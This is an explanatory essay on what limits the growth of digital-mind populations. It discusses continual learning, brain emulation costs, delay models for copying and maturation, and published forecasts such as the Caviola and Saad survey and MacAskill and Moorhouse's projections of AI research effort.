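Updating the weights can also erase what the model learned earlier. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in small networks more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models. In an early example, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) taught a network to add one to other numbers and then to add two, and it quickly lost the first skill.

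Forgetting happens because the same weights store many things. Let *L*_old and *L*_new be the network's errors on old and new material, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases an error fastest. A training step of size *η* moves the weights against the gradient of *L*_new, and this changes the old error by approximately

−*η* ∇*L*_old · ∇*L*_new

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, their dot product is negative and the old error rises. Mixing old examples into the new lessons reduces the damage, because each step must then fit both the old and the new examples. The brain seems to avoid the problem by first storing new memories separately, in the hippocampus, while the cortex changes more slowly.

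Models trained with recent methods forget much less. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on old ones. Ordinary training on all the weights cut its score on the old facts by 89 per cent. Changing only the few stored entries most relevant to the new facts cut the score by 11 per cent, and the model learned just as much.

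Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a model as its own teacher. Only the teacher has a worked example in its context, and training adjusts the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. The weights then store an ability that the model previously had only when given the example. One model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

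That is real progress, but an employee picks up thousands of small lessons in a year, far more than the several skills learned in the laboratory. Richard Sutton, whose work underlies much of trial-and-error machine learning, is more confident. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that he considers forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. The main published test of that algorithm, in 2024, addressed a different problem, in which networks that train for a long time gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Sutton has also co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

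Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In June 2026 Patel was still describing it as the next breakthrough.

### Experience in place of teachers

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want agents to learn mainly from what happens when they act. They argue that models that imitate people cannot discover what people do not know, and that human raters also limit models by marking down good ideas the raters fail to recognise. They propose that an agent should have a continuous stream of experience that lasts for years, and should learn from "grounded rewards", signals that come from the results of its actions. A health assistant could learn from a user's sleep and heart rate, and an AI scientist from the measured strength of a new material.

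Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a program that writes formal proofs, started with about 100,000 proofs based on human work. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks each step, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Without this kind of contact with reality, Silver and Sutton say, an agent becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge. For example, an agent trained on human thinking from a thousand years ago might explain physics in theistic terms.

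Their proposal reduces the need for human teachers, but people remain part of the environment. In one example, a user reports whether a cake tasted good. Some rewards also come slowly. A language tutor has to wait for exam results, and an agent trying to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere might wait years.

Patel's 2026 essay explains why some experience is hard to copy even when success is easy to check. A thousand agents can practise on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising at its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, but this takes a lot of labour. Hesitant clients and suspicious suppliers are harder to imitate, and agents cannot restart a failed negotiation with a real one.

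### When a lesson needs a person

Copies don't have to repeat most of the learning from others that Tomasello and Henrich describe, because they inherit the culture that training put into the weights, including whatever the hired experts managed to explain. Developers can reuse the same text and lessons for the next generation, and they need new teachers only for skills that nobody has recorded yet.

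Digital minds need to learn how each workplace operates only once, because copies can share that knowledge as a file, a cache or an add-on to the weights. A later model probably couldn't use its predecessor's cache or add-on, but it could read the same records. Each copy has to learn separately only if it needs to know something different from the others, such as its own client's preferences. Even then, the copies can all learn at the same time.

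Human attention becomes the limit if a person has to teach each copy separately. Suppose *H* people each teach for *a* hours a week and every copy needs *h* hours of lessons. The number of new copies ready each week is then

*Ha* / *h*

If each copy needed twenty hours of a teacher's time, a thousand teachers working thirty hours a week could prepare 1,500 copies a week. Preparing as many agents as Anthropic was running in August 2026 would take 20 weeks, and preparing a million would take nearly 13 years. The population would grow by the same number each week instead of doubling, unless copies could take over the teaching.

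This limit could apply to therapists, negotiators or managers, whose work depends on individual people getting to know and trust them. It is much less likely to hold back AI research within one company, where thousands of instances share the same code, goals and colleagues, and can all start from what one well-taught instance has learned.

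## How long the first mind takes to make

Before anyone can copy a well-taught instance, somebody has to make a first mind that can learn the job. Some critics think this will take so much programming that no explosion can follow. The amount of programming depends on whether people write down what the mind should know, let a network learn it from data, or copy it from a brain that already knows it.

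### Sixty people for fifty years

Alan Turing estimated the cost of the first method in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and guessed that it would need about a billion binary digits of storage, half as much as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Turing himself wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his pace every day for fifty years would write

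60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 ≈ 1.1 billion digits

as long as they never had to throw anything away. He thought a quicker method desirable.

Turing suggested programming a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then teaching it. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so he hoped the programming would be easy. He assumed the teaching would take about as much work as it does for a human child. An experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another design. This resembles evolution but should go faster, because the experimenter can guess which changes will help. Turing did not think the pupil needed a complete body. He cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, as evidence that education works whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

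Douglas Lenat chose the first method anyway. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in formal logic, including facts too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that people stop buying things when they die. He expected Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it knew enough to understand the text. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 history of the project, Cyc's staff spent about 2,000 person-years and $200 million on some 30 million statements. That is about two thirds of the 3,000 person-years Turing's sixty people would have needed. Companies found uses for Cyc, but it never read well enough to learn the rest on its own.

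Cyc is good evidence that writing knowledge down by hand is slow, and some evidence that it does not work at all. A second copy of Cyc would have taken very little time to make, but improving it took a lot of labor. If the first 30 million statements took 2,000 person-years, the next 30 million would probably have taken about 2,000 more, because Cyc could not generate them itself.

### Six hundred lines of code

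Training moves most of this work from people to machines. For example, nanoGPT, a program Andrej Karpathy wrote for teaching, uses about 600 lines of code to describe a network and the procedure for adjusting it. This code corresponds to Turing's little mechanism. Eight chips running it for four days can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That version's 124 million weights correspond to Turing's blank sheets.

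The programs behind a leading model are far longer, since they must prepare the data and coordinate thousands of chips, but they contain hardly any of the facts the model can produce. Jeff Dean, a senior engineer at Google, said that 500 lines of code had replaced 500,000 when the company rebuilt its translation service around a neural network.

The education is also much shorter than Turing assumed. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek completed the main training of its V3 model, on 14.8 trillion tokens, in less than two months with 2,048 chips. Preparation and testing take additional time. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. The research on how to train such networks took decades and goes back to a mathematical model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943, but developers do not have to repeat that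 research for each new model.

AI systems now write much of the remaining code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared programs in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic measured this itself, and it sells Claude as a programming tool. If the figure is right, a shortage of programmers is unlikely to hold up the next model.

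The 80 per cent figure does not show how much faster the next model will arrive. It could mean that people write as much code as before and Claude adds four times that amount, that the total has not changed and people write a fifth of what they used to, or that Claude uses more lines than a person would for the same job. Coding is also only part of the work. If it took 30 per cent of the time needed to make a new model and Claude reduced that to zero, the model would arrive about 1.4 times as fast, because the training run and the experiments would take as long as before. People still have to decide what the code should do, and Kirgis and colleagues found agents much weaker at that kind of judgment than at engineering.

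### Copying a finished brain

Brain emulation would need neither the hand-written knowledge nor the education. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from imitation. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. An emulation reproduces the brain processes that generate the behaviour, so it should either have the memory or report that it doesn't.

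To scan a brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then maps the brain by following every neuron from slice to slice and marking the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. People correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. To simulate the brain, programmers give each neuron an equation that determines when it fires, and a computer calculates how activity spreads through the map. The map does not provide every number in those equations, so researchers also need recordings of living brains to estimate the rest.

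Much of what a person has learned by the age of thirty is stored in the pattern and strength of the brain's connections. A faithful emulation of that brain would start with the experience of thirty years of upbringing, schooling and work, and so would every copy. Chiang's character Ana is right that this experience takes twenty years to create, but the person being emulated has already gained it through an ordinary childhood. Hanson's economy of copied workers depends on emulations starting with that experience.

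The emulation would still need some kind of body. A human brain receives constant signals from eyes, skin, muscles and hormones, and acts by sending signals back. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on the long-term effects of AI, thinks a simple virtual body would do at first. In his *Digital People FAQ*, an emulated person works in a virtual office with a virtual keyboard, and could probably learn to control a robot much as patients learn to control implants. Zanichelli and colleagues say an emulation must also receive body-wide chemical signals, which would make the body harder to simulate. In either case, an owner could copy a simulated body together with the mind.

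### A biologist and an emulator

*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012) includes an exchange about whether making such a mind is feasible. The biologist Dennis Bray begins with a 2010 talk in which the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski said that reverse engineering the brain was within reach. Someone asked why, if scientists understood nerve cells so well, they could not cure ALS, a disease that destroys them. Bray thinks this was a fair question. A single synapse contains hundreds of kinds of protein, and its strength keeps changing. A brain also needs years of development in a working body, and Bray knows of no one who has suggested how to give a silicon device the same.

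Bray's best example is a simulation that IBM announced in 2009, with a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses, about as many as in a cat's brain. The simulation produced waves of activity but could not tell day from night, and Bray judges it less effective than an electric kettle.

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, replies that Bray has answered a different question. He argues that understanding the brain well enough to design a similar one is very hard, but recording a particular brain and reproducing what it does may be easier and mainly needs better instruments. In his own chapter, Koene compares emulation to copying a painting speck by speck, which doesn't require the painter's skill.

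Copying an existing brain answers Bray's point about development, since an emulator records the outcome of a childhood and does not have to repeat it. IBM's simulation failed because its wiring came from a statistical recipe and not from an actual cat. But whoever copies a brain still has to know how fine the details to be copied are. Koene suggests that a single on-off switch might represent the effect of certain regulating molecules on a neuron. That may be true, but finding out takes the kind of biology Bray describes.

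Neither of them discusses another drawback of copying a brain without understanding it. Somebody who can emulate a brain without knowing how it works can make a million copies but cannot design a better one. The population would therefore explode first, and the copies would have to do the neuroscience. Bray was optimistic about ordinary AI, and thought that within a decade machines could match people at any intellectual task that could be specified, using methods that had little to do with the brain.

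### Flies, mice and the price of a neuron

The brain wiring of small animals is now known down to the individual synapse, whereas Bray wrote earlier that nobody knew this for any brain region. The report by Zanichelli and colleagues describes the maps. The table takes its neuron counts from *Research Report*, a web version of their work, and its last two columns multiply these counts by a price per neuron.

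| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | At $100 a neuron | At $1 a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | complete since 1986 | $30,000 | $300 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | whole brain imaged, proofreading under way in 2025 | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | complete | $14 million | $140,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | $7 billion | $70 million |
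| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | $8.6 trillion | $86 billion |

The newest map, from September 2026, covers the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), citing the scientific paper, reports that seven electron microscopes ran for more than a year and that proofreading took 44 person-years, or one person-year for about every 3,800 neurons. At that rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take more than 18,000 person-years and a human brain about 23 million, though mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

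Nobody plans to do it at that rate. Zanichelli and colleagues put the full cost of mapping at about $16,500 a neuron for the first roundworm and $100 for recent zebrafish, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 by 2030. Reaching that price depends on software taking over the proofreading. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Imaging alone would take 20 microscopes about five years. Since that estimate, AI systems have cut some tracing errors at least tenfold. Even at $1 a neuron, a human map would cost about as much as a large technology company spends on data centres in a year, but someone would have to pay for it only once.

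Turning a brain map into a working mind would also take much more work. Researchers mapped the roundworm's nervous system forty years ago, but models based on that map still reproduce only some of the animal's behaviour. Nobody has recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once, and most maps lack the chemical detail needed to work out how strongly each synapse acts.

Research on flies shows how much a simulation can do without that information. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated a fly's brain using the same simple equation for every neuron. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant. The model correctly predicted which circuits take part in feeding and grooming. In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, said it had connected this brain model to a simulated body and seen several behaviours. According to The Decoder's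 *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had released the existing brain model but not the new connection to the body. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that the scan did not include the nerves that drive the legs, so Eon linked brain signals to ready-made patterns of movement. The simulated fly also cannot form long-term memories. Eon plans to emulate a mouse within two years.

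Realistic movement in a simulated animal is weaker evidence than it seems that its brain has been copied correctly. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated fly the wiring of a roundworm, which has no legs. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's nerve signals into leg movements, and the fly walked very realistically. The trained network can evidently produce good walking whatever brain it is connected to. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) makes a similar criticism of videos of simulated flies playing computer games, which appeared after the new fly map. In most of the demonstrations whose code he could find, the fly's brain does not carry out the whole process from seeing to moving.

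One of these videos does illustrate how much longer the first effort can take than later ones. Scientists had worked on the map for ten years. 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026) reports that a graduate student, with help from GPT-6 Astra, had the map steering a fly in the game Minecraft two days after publication.

Computing power is not the main obstacle to a first emulation. In November 2025, the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* described a simulation of mouse cortex on a supercomputer. But hardware would limit the number of copies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each simulated mouse neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If a human neuron needs no more, an emulated human brain would take up 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, which is all the fast memory in about 100 to 190 GB200 racks. The 48,000 racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would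 hold a few hundred emulated people, compared with at least 14 million instances of a language model. Sending an emulated person to another data centre over a 100-gigabit link would take 29 to 57 hours.

Koene argued in 2012 that emulation might arrive before other forms of human-level AI, because it was a well-defined problem of collecting data, while nobody knew which path to AI would work. According to a summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), faithful models of insects and small fish are plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Human emulation would still be far off. Karnofsky expects advanced AI to come first and speed up the neuroscience, and events since 2012 favour his view.

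### A list that keeps growing

In the same 2012 collection, the philosophers Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti argue for a more general cause of delay. Researchers who succeed at one part of intelligence discover other parts they had overlooked, so progress slows as machines become more human-like. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at particular angles, which looked like a first step towards artificial sight. The study of vision then split into separate fields for motion, colour, shape, faces and attention, each with its own difficulties.

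Plebe and Perconti express this as a formula. Let *b*_p be a machine's performance on one mental process, *p*, from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (fully intelligent). The distance still to go is

*D* = Σ (1 − *b*_p)

summed over all the processes that researchers have identified. Each shortfall shrinks exponentially with research, but every few years some processes give rise to new ones, on which machines start at zero. In their two examples, *D* rises over a century.

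That result depends on adding the shortfalls instead of averaging them. If the list of processes grows at a steady rate *g* and each shortfall shrinks at a rate *k*, the total rises for as long as the list grows, however good the research is. But the average shortfall settles at about

*g* / (*g* + *k*)

which is 48 per cent for the numbers in one of their examples and 30 per cent for the other. A machine in this model becomes nearly perfect at everything on the original list and holds its ground on a list that keeps getting longer. Plebe and Perconti also try a version in which later processes matter less and appear less often. *D* then stops rising but doesn't fall towards zero.

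Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, replied that if each step towards human intelligence were harder than the last, the final stretch of evolution should have taken longest. Instead, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, an ape-like ancestor of ours, and only a few million more to get from there to humans. Yudkowsky added that Plebe and Perconti leave out the feedback that would begin once AI systems design AI systems.

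His evolutionary argument counts against a steep rise in difficulty, though evolutionary timing is as weak a guide to difficulty here as it was in Brooks's argument. His claim that technology, too, has turned roughly constant effort into growing results is less convincing, because the AI research workforce has grown almost as fast as the efficiency of the software. He also complained that nobody had built a model that fitted the record and included the feedback. Economists have since built several, and some of their estimates imply acceleration while others imply slowdown.

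Events since 2012 have gone against the slowdown hypothesis in its general form. Plebe and Perconti wrote that no machine had ever designed a new algorithm. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Plebe and Perconti also expected each ability to need its own line of research, but very similar networks now learn language, programming and the interpretation of images. They were right that the list of needed abilities would grow. When machines could barely hold a conversation, few people worried about whether they could estimate distances, choose where to look next or learn a job over six months. The feedback Yudkowsky described has not yet proved strong enough to sustain itself, so his larger claim remains untested.

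### The second generation

If the first capable mind takes a long time to make, growth starts later, but later growth is slower only if each new generation takes a comparable effort. If the first mind takes 75 years and each later generation takes one year, the fifth generation arrives four years after the first. If every generation took 75 years, the fifth would arrive 300 years after the first.

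Hand-written knowledge is the method most likely to have that problem, as happened with Cyc. An emulated brain might have it too, if improving one required a full understanding of how the brain works, which copying one does not. Trained networks have done much better so far. GPT-4 came 73 years after Turing's paper but less than three years after GPT-3.

That period lasted only three years because computing grew quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, training GPT-4 took nearly seventy times as much computation as training GPT-3. A developer whose computing doubles every six months can increase it seventyfold in about three years. If it doubled only every two years, the same increase would take more than twelve years, though better software could reduce the computation needed.

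## How the delays combine, and what forecasters expect

A slow step can postpone a population's growth, slow it permanently or hardly affect it, depending on where the step falls. A short calculation shows how much these outcomes differ. Its round numbers are illustrative and are not a forecast.

### If every mind had to grow up

Let *N*(*t*) be the number of digital minds after *t* years. Suppose that a new mind has to mature for *a* years before it can help to make others, and that each mature mind then produces *b* new ones a year, along with the hardware to run them. If nobody deletes any minds, the mature ones are those that already existed *a* years ago, so

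*dN/dt* = *b* *N*(*t* − *a*)

Such a population settles into growth at a constant rate, *r*. (Here *r* is a growth rate, not the returns parameter in the models of research.) At that rate, the population *a* years ago was e^(−*ra*) times its present size, so this is also the fraction of today's minds that are mature. Each mature mind produces *b* new ones a year, and the population as a whole therefore grows at

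*r* = *b* e^(−*ra*)

The growth rate *r* appears on both sides of the equation because fast growth fills the population with immature minds, which slows the growth. We can solve the equation by trial and error. If *b* = 1 and *a* = 20, trying *r* = 0.11 gives e^(−2.2) on the right-hand side, which is also about 0.11. The doubling time, ln 2 / *r*, is then 6.3 years.

| Time to mature (*a*), with *b* = 1 | Doubling time | Share of minds that are mature | From one mature mind to 10,000 minds |
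|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 months | 100% | 9.2 years |
| 1 month | 9.0 months | 93% | 9.9 years |
| 1 year | 14.7 months | 57% | 16 years |
| 5 years | 2.6 years | 27% | 33 years |
| 20 years | 6.3 years | 11% | 74 years |

A month of preparation for every copy delays the ten-thousandth mind by about nine months, while a twenty-year childhood delays it by 65 years. The earlier figure of 265 years assumed that a grown mind could raise only one other every twenty years, instead of starting a new one each year. A long childhood also wastes hardware, because nearly nine tenths of the minds running on it would be too young to help. If the upbringing could run at ten times human speed, *a* would fall from twenty years to two and the doubling time to about 20 months, but any part of the upbringing that needs human company could not be sped up this way.

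Copying makes *a* nearly zero because each copy starts with the weights of a mature mind. Even three months of separate learning for every copy would lengthen the doubling time only from 8.3 to about 10 months.

For copies, *b* depends on the supply of hardware. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the population grows 2.7-fold a year, somewhat less than the 3.4-fold growth in running capacity that Epoch AI projects. More hardware speeds growth much less when minds mature slowly. Raising *b* to 10 cuts the doubling time from 8.3 months to 25 days if copies mature immediately, but only from 6.3 years to 3.5 years if they take twenty years to mature.

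### Delays that fall elsewhere

If copies need no time to mature, a twenty-year delay before the first mind means the population reaches ten thousand after 29 years instead of nine.

A delayed population may even start larger, because people keep buying chips for other purposes in the meantime, so more hardware is available when the first mind arrives. Forecasters call this a compute overhang. If computing capacity grew 3.4-fold a year, four more years of delay would make room for more than 130 times as many copies on the first day. A four-year ban on copying could end in a similar jump, unless it also stopped people from building data centres.

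A delay in each new generation slows gains in ability more than growth in numbers. If every generation needs two consecutive years of real-time experience, five generations take ten years no matter how many copies run. The number of minds could grow 22,000-fold in that time.

These delays can occur together. Suppose the first mind arrives ten years from now, every copy needs a month to settle in, and each later generation takes two years. Twenty years from now, there would be about 10,500 minds, and the fifth successor generation would just be ready. If each copy needed a twenty-year childhood instead of a month, there would be eleven minds, and the ten new ones would still be growing up.

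The formula no longer applies if each copy needs something that digital minds cannot supply. If *S* is the stock of that input, such as robots or hours of human teaching, and *s* is the amount each mind needs, the number of useful minds is the smaller of *C* / *c* and *S* / *s*. Suppose a company has chips for a million minds but only 10,000 robots, and each mind needs a robot to be useful. If its stock of chips grows 3.4-fold a year and its stock of robots doubles each year, after five years the company can run 454 million minds but use only 320,000 of them, and faster copying or cheaper chips would not raise that second number.

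### Sixty-seven opinions

Published forecasts differ in what they count and which delays they include. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen did research on digital minds, 18 worked in AI research or policy, and 7 were professional forecasters. Twenty were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academic specialists, and 4 claimed no specific expertise.

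The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. It counted only those with a "welfare capacity", the capacity to be benefited or harmed, at least roughly as great as a typical person's.

The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will create one. The median probability that this will happen was 4.5 per cent by the end of 2025, 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. For 2040, the median was about 50 per cent among digital minds researchers and AI specialists, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters, too few to represent their profession.

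For their questions about growth, Caviola and Saad told all respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Respondents then estimated how many years all digital minds together would take to match the welfare capacity of a given number of people.

| Number of people matched | Median answer | Mean answer, leaving out "never" | Doubling time implied by the medians since the previous row |
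|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years | 1.2 months |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years | 1.2 months |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years | 3.6 months |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years | 6 months |

The last column treats the medians as points on one curve that starts from a single mind equal to one person. Perhaps no respondent had this curve in mind, but its shape makes sense. Growth is fast in the first years because copies fill hardware that already exists. The later doubling time of six months matches the recent growth of OpenAI's computing power. The median answers therefore seem to imply that copies mature almost at once and that hardware soon limits growth.

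The high means come from a minority who expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years. Some respondents thought there might be little demand for conscious machines, or that governments would restrict them. One described a future in which a million digital minds appear within five years, before anyone has thought much about it. People might then realise what they had made and stop, so the total would not reach a billion for hundreds of years. If the minds had a drive to reproduce, the total might reach a billion within another couple of years. A catastrophe could also destroy the machines the minds run on.

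Caviola and Saad call this kind of growth a takeoff. Takeoffs can vary in speed, in when they begin, in the population at which they level off, and in whether they proceed smoothly or in jumps. The median answers describe a fast takeoff if "fast" means matching ten billion people within ten years, because they imply passing that mark in under seven. Different kinds of minds may also take off separately. Emulated people would need so much memory that their number could stay in the hundreds while trained networks numbered in the millions.

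One reason respondents gave for thinking that conscious machines might come before artificial general intelligence (AGI) was that only AGI needs robots. The survey defined AGI as a system that equals or surpasses people at almost all economically valuable tasks, some of which are physical, whereas a mind could probably have experiences without a robot body. Most respondents still expected AGI to come first. Respondents also listed robotics as a possible limit on growth if the only digital minds anyone wanted were ones that controlled robots.

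One respondent argued that computing need not prevent a population of a trillion digital minds. If each mind needs as much computing as a human brain, which the respondent put at 10^15 operations a second, a trillion minds would need 10^27 operations a second. That is nearly nine million times the capacity that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI was using to run its models in late 2025. A company that started with that capacity and increased it 3.4-fold a year would need about thirteen years to reach 10^27 with hardware alone, though better software could shorten that time.

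The growth figures are conditional on a digital mind being created by 2040, which the median respondent thought less likely than not. One respondent pointed out that if someone creates a digital mind that soon, such minds are presumably easy to make, so more should quickly follow. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The answers are best read as the reasoning of people who have thought about the question, and are weak evidence of what experts in general believe. In the question booklet, *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios*, Caviola and Saad said they planned to repeat the survey every year, which could show whether progress in AI changes these views.

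### Companions or workers

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) counts AI systems that show enough of five outward traits: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a physical or digital environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. This lets him avoid deciding which systems are conscious. He makes one estimate from the uses people might have for such systems and another from the growth of AI chips, assuming that only a small fraction of the chips' capacity goes to digital minds.

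Together, the estimates suggest hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but these figures are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Robots make up a small share. In the median case, most of the minds are companions, personal secretaries and game characters that exist only on servers.

Shiller thinks there will be enough computing for the most obvious uses, so the main limit is how many digital minds people want. He assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, about as long as its owner wants to talk. A week has 168 hours, so one continuously running instance could in principle serve as 28 friends. A hundred million friends would need hardware for about 3.6 million instances, or several times that if everyone wanted to talk in the evening. His numbers therefore cannot be compared directly with counts of instances running at the same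 time.

Human attention is the scarce input that limits growth here, as teachers or robots are in other cases. A person can keep up with only so many friends, artificial or not, so the population of digital companions would level off once most people who wanted some had them. Digital workers and characters in simulations have no such limit. Shiller finds that they make up most of the average population across all his scenarios, because their numbers become enormous in a few unlikely ones.

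Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents disagree with him about the typical case. Their median estimate was that only 10 per cent of digital minds would be designed for conversation with people ten years after the first one, though about a third expected a majority. Part of the difference may come from definitions, since a company can sell a friendly personality without knowing whether it feels anything. The disagreement matters for growth because a population of digital researchers or office workers could keep growing long after everyone had enough companions.

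### Research effort after parity

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would be needed to contribute as much. They estimate that the computing available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that models of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year. Multiplying the two gives an "AI population" that grows 25-fold a year, doubling every 2.6 months, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year.

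Multiplying the two factors probably overstates the growth, as it does with Epoch AI's later and higher figures, because the fall in cost comes partly from cheaper chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse based their tenfold figure mainly on prices. A model as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and they found a better one for about $0.04.

They think AI research effort is fairly likely to match human effort within two decades, and they then ask what would happen in the ten years after that. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing and better AI does not speed up its own improvement. Each year, the hardware for running models doubles and efficiency improves 2.5-fold, so research effort grows fivefold. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year. If there were 100,000 AI researchers at the start, the conservative rate would take their number past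 the world's ten million or so human researchers in less than three years and to eight billion in seven. At the aggressive rate, the first would take less than a year and a half and the second three and a half years.

Both scenarios assume that copies start work fully trained and that no generation has to wait for years of new experience. Even the conservative one relies more on software than on chips, with software efficiency improving about ten-thousandfold over ten years and hardware a thousandfold. Without a feedback loop to drive software progress, researchers would have to keep finding improvements at that rate as the easy ones run out. Estimates of the returns to research do not settle whether this is possible.

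In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a century of technological progress in ten years requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold because experiments need equipment and some, such as drug trials, cannot be hurried. In the conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold, which is 1,000 times the higher requirement. They also argue that slow fields need not hold back the rest, since mathematics and computer science could advance a century even if particle physics stood still.

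That argument works for technological progress as a whole, which is an average over many fields, but not for chip production, where every step has to work. A hundred years of progress in mathematics would not replace a missing machine. The average pace of technology could therefore rise tenfold while the slowest part of chip production still limited the number of digital minds.

### Counting workers instead of instances

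Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the capacity to run about 7 million digital workers in October 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to roughly 300 million. Its one-line summary of the same calculation gives the figure as tens of millions. The estimate starts from the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips devoted to running models. Epoch AI uses this hardware figure and reports of ChatGPT's use to calculate that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

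The harder step is deciding how many tokens equal a day's work. If people think at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI had the equivalent of nearly 80 million workers. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get its median estimate.

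Another method divides the company's computing power by that of a human brain. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI could have run only about 100,000 minds, roughly one seven-hundredth of the highest estimate. Hardware that grows 3.4-fold a year multiplies by 700 in a little over five years, so an error that large in *c* would shift the date at which a population reached a given size by about five years, without changing its growth rate.

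The count of seven million assumes each worker is ready as soon as it starts. That is more than three times the workforce of the world's largest employer, and hundreds of times the number of people at the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000. If the models could do those people's jobs, adding more such staff would cost very little.

### Older forecasts and what followed

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky argued that an economy able to copy people could double every year or even every month. He considered the lack of human bodies a minor problem, because digital people could do everything needed to increase the supply of computers. Later work on self-building factories supports yearly doubling for an economy in which robots do all the work, but not monthly doubling with present technology.

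A year later, Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, estimated the size of the first population. He drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the brain as a guide to how much computing an AI system would need. He supposed that training the first human-level system, around 2036, would take 10^30 operations and that running it would take 10^14 a second. The computing used for training could then run the system for

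10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 300 million years, which is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each.

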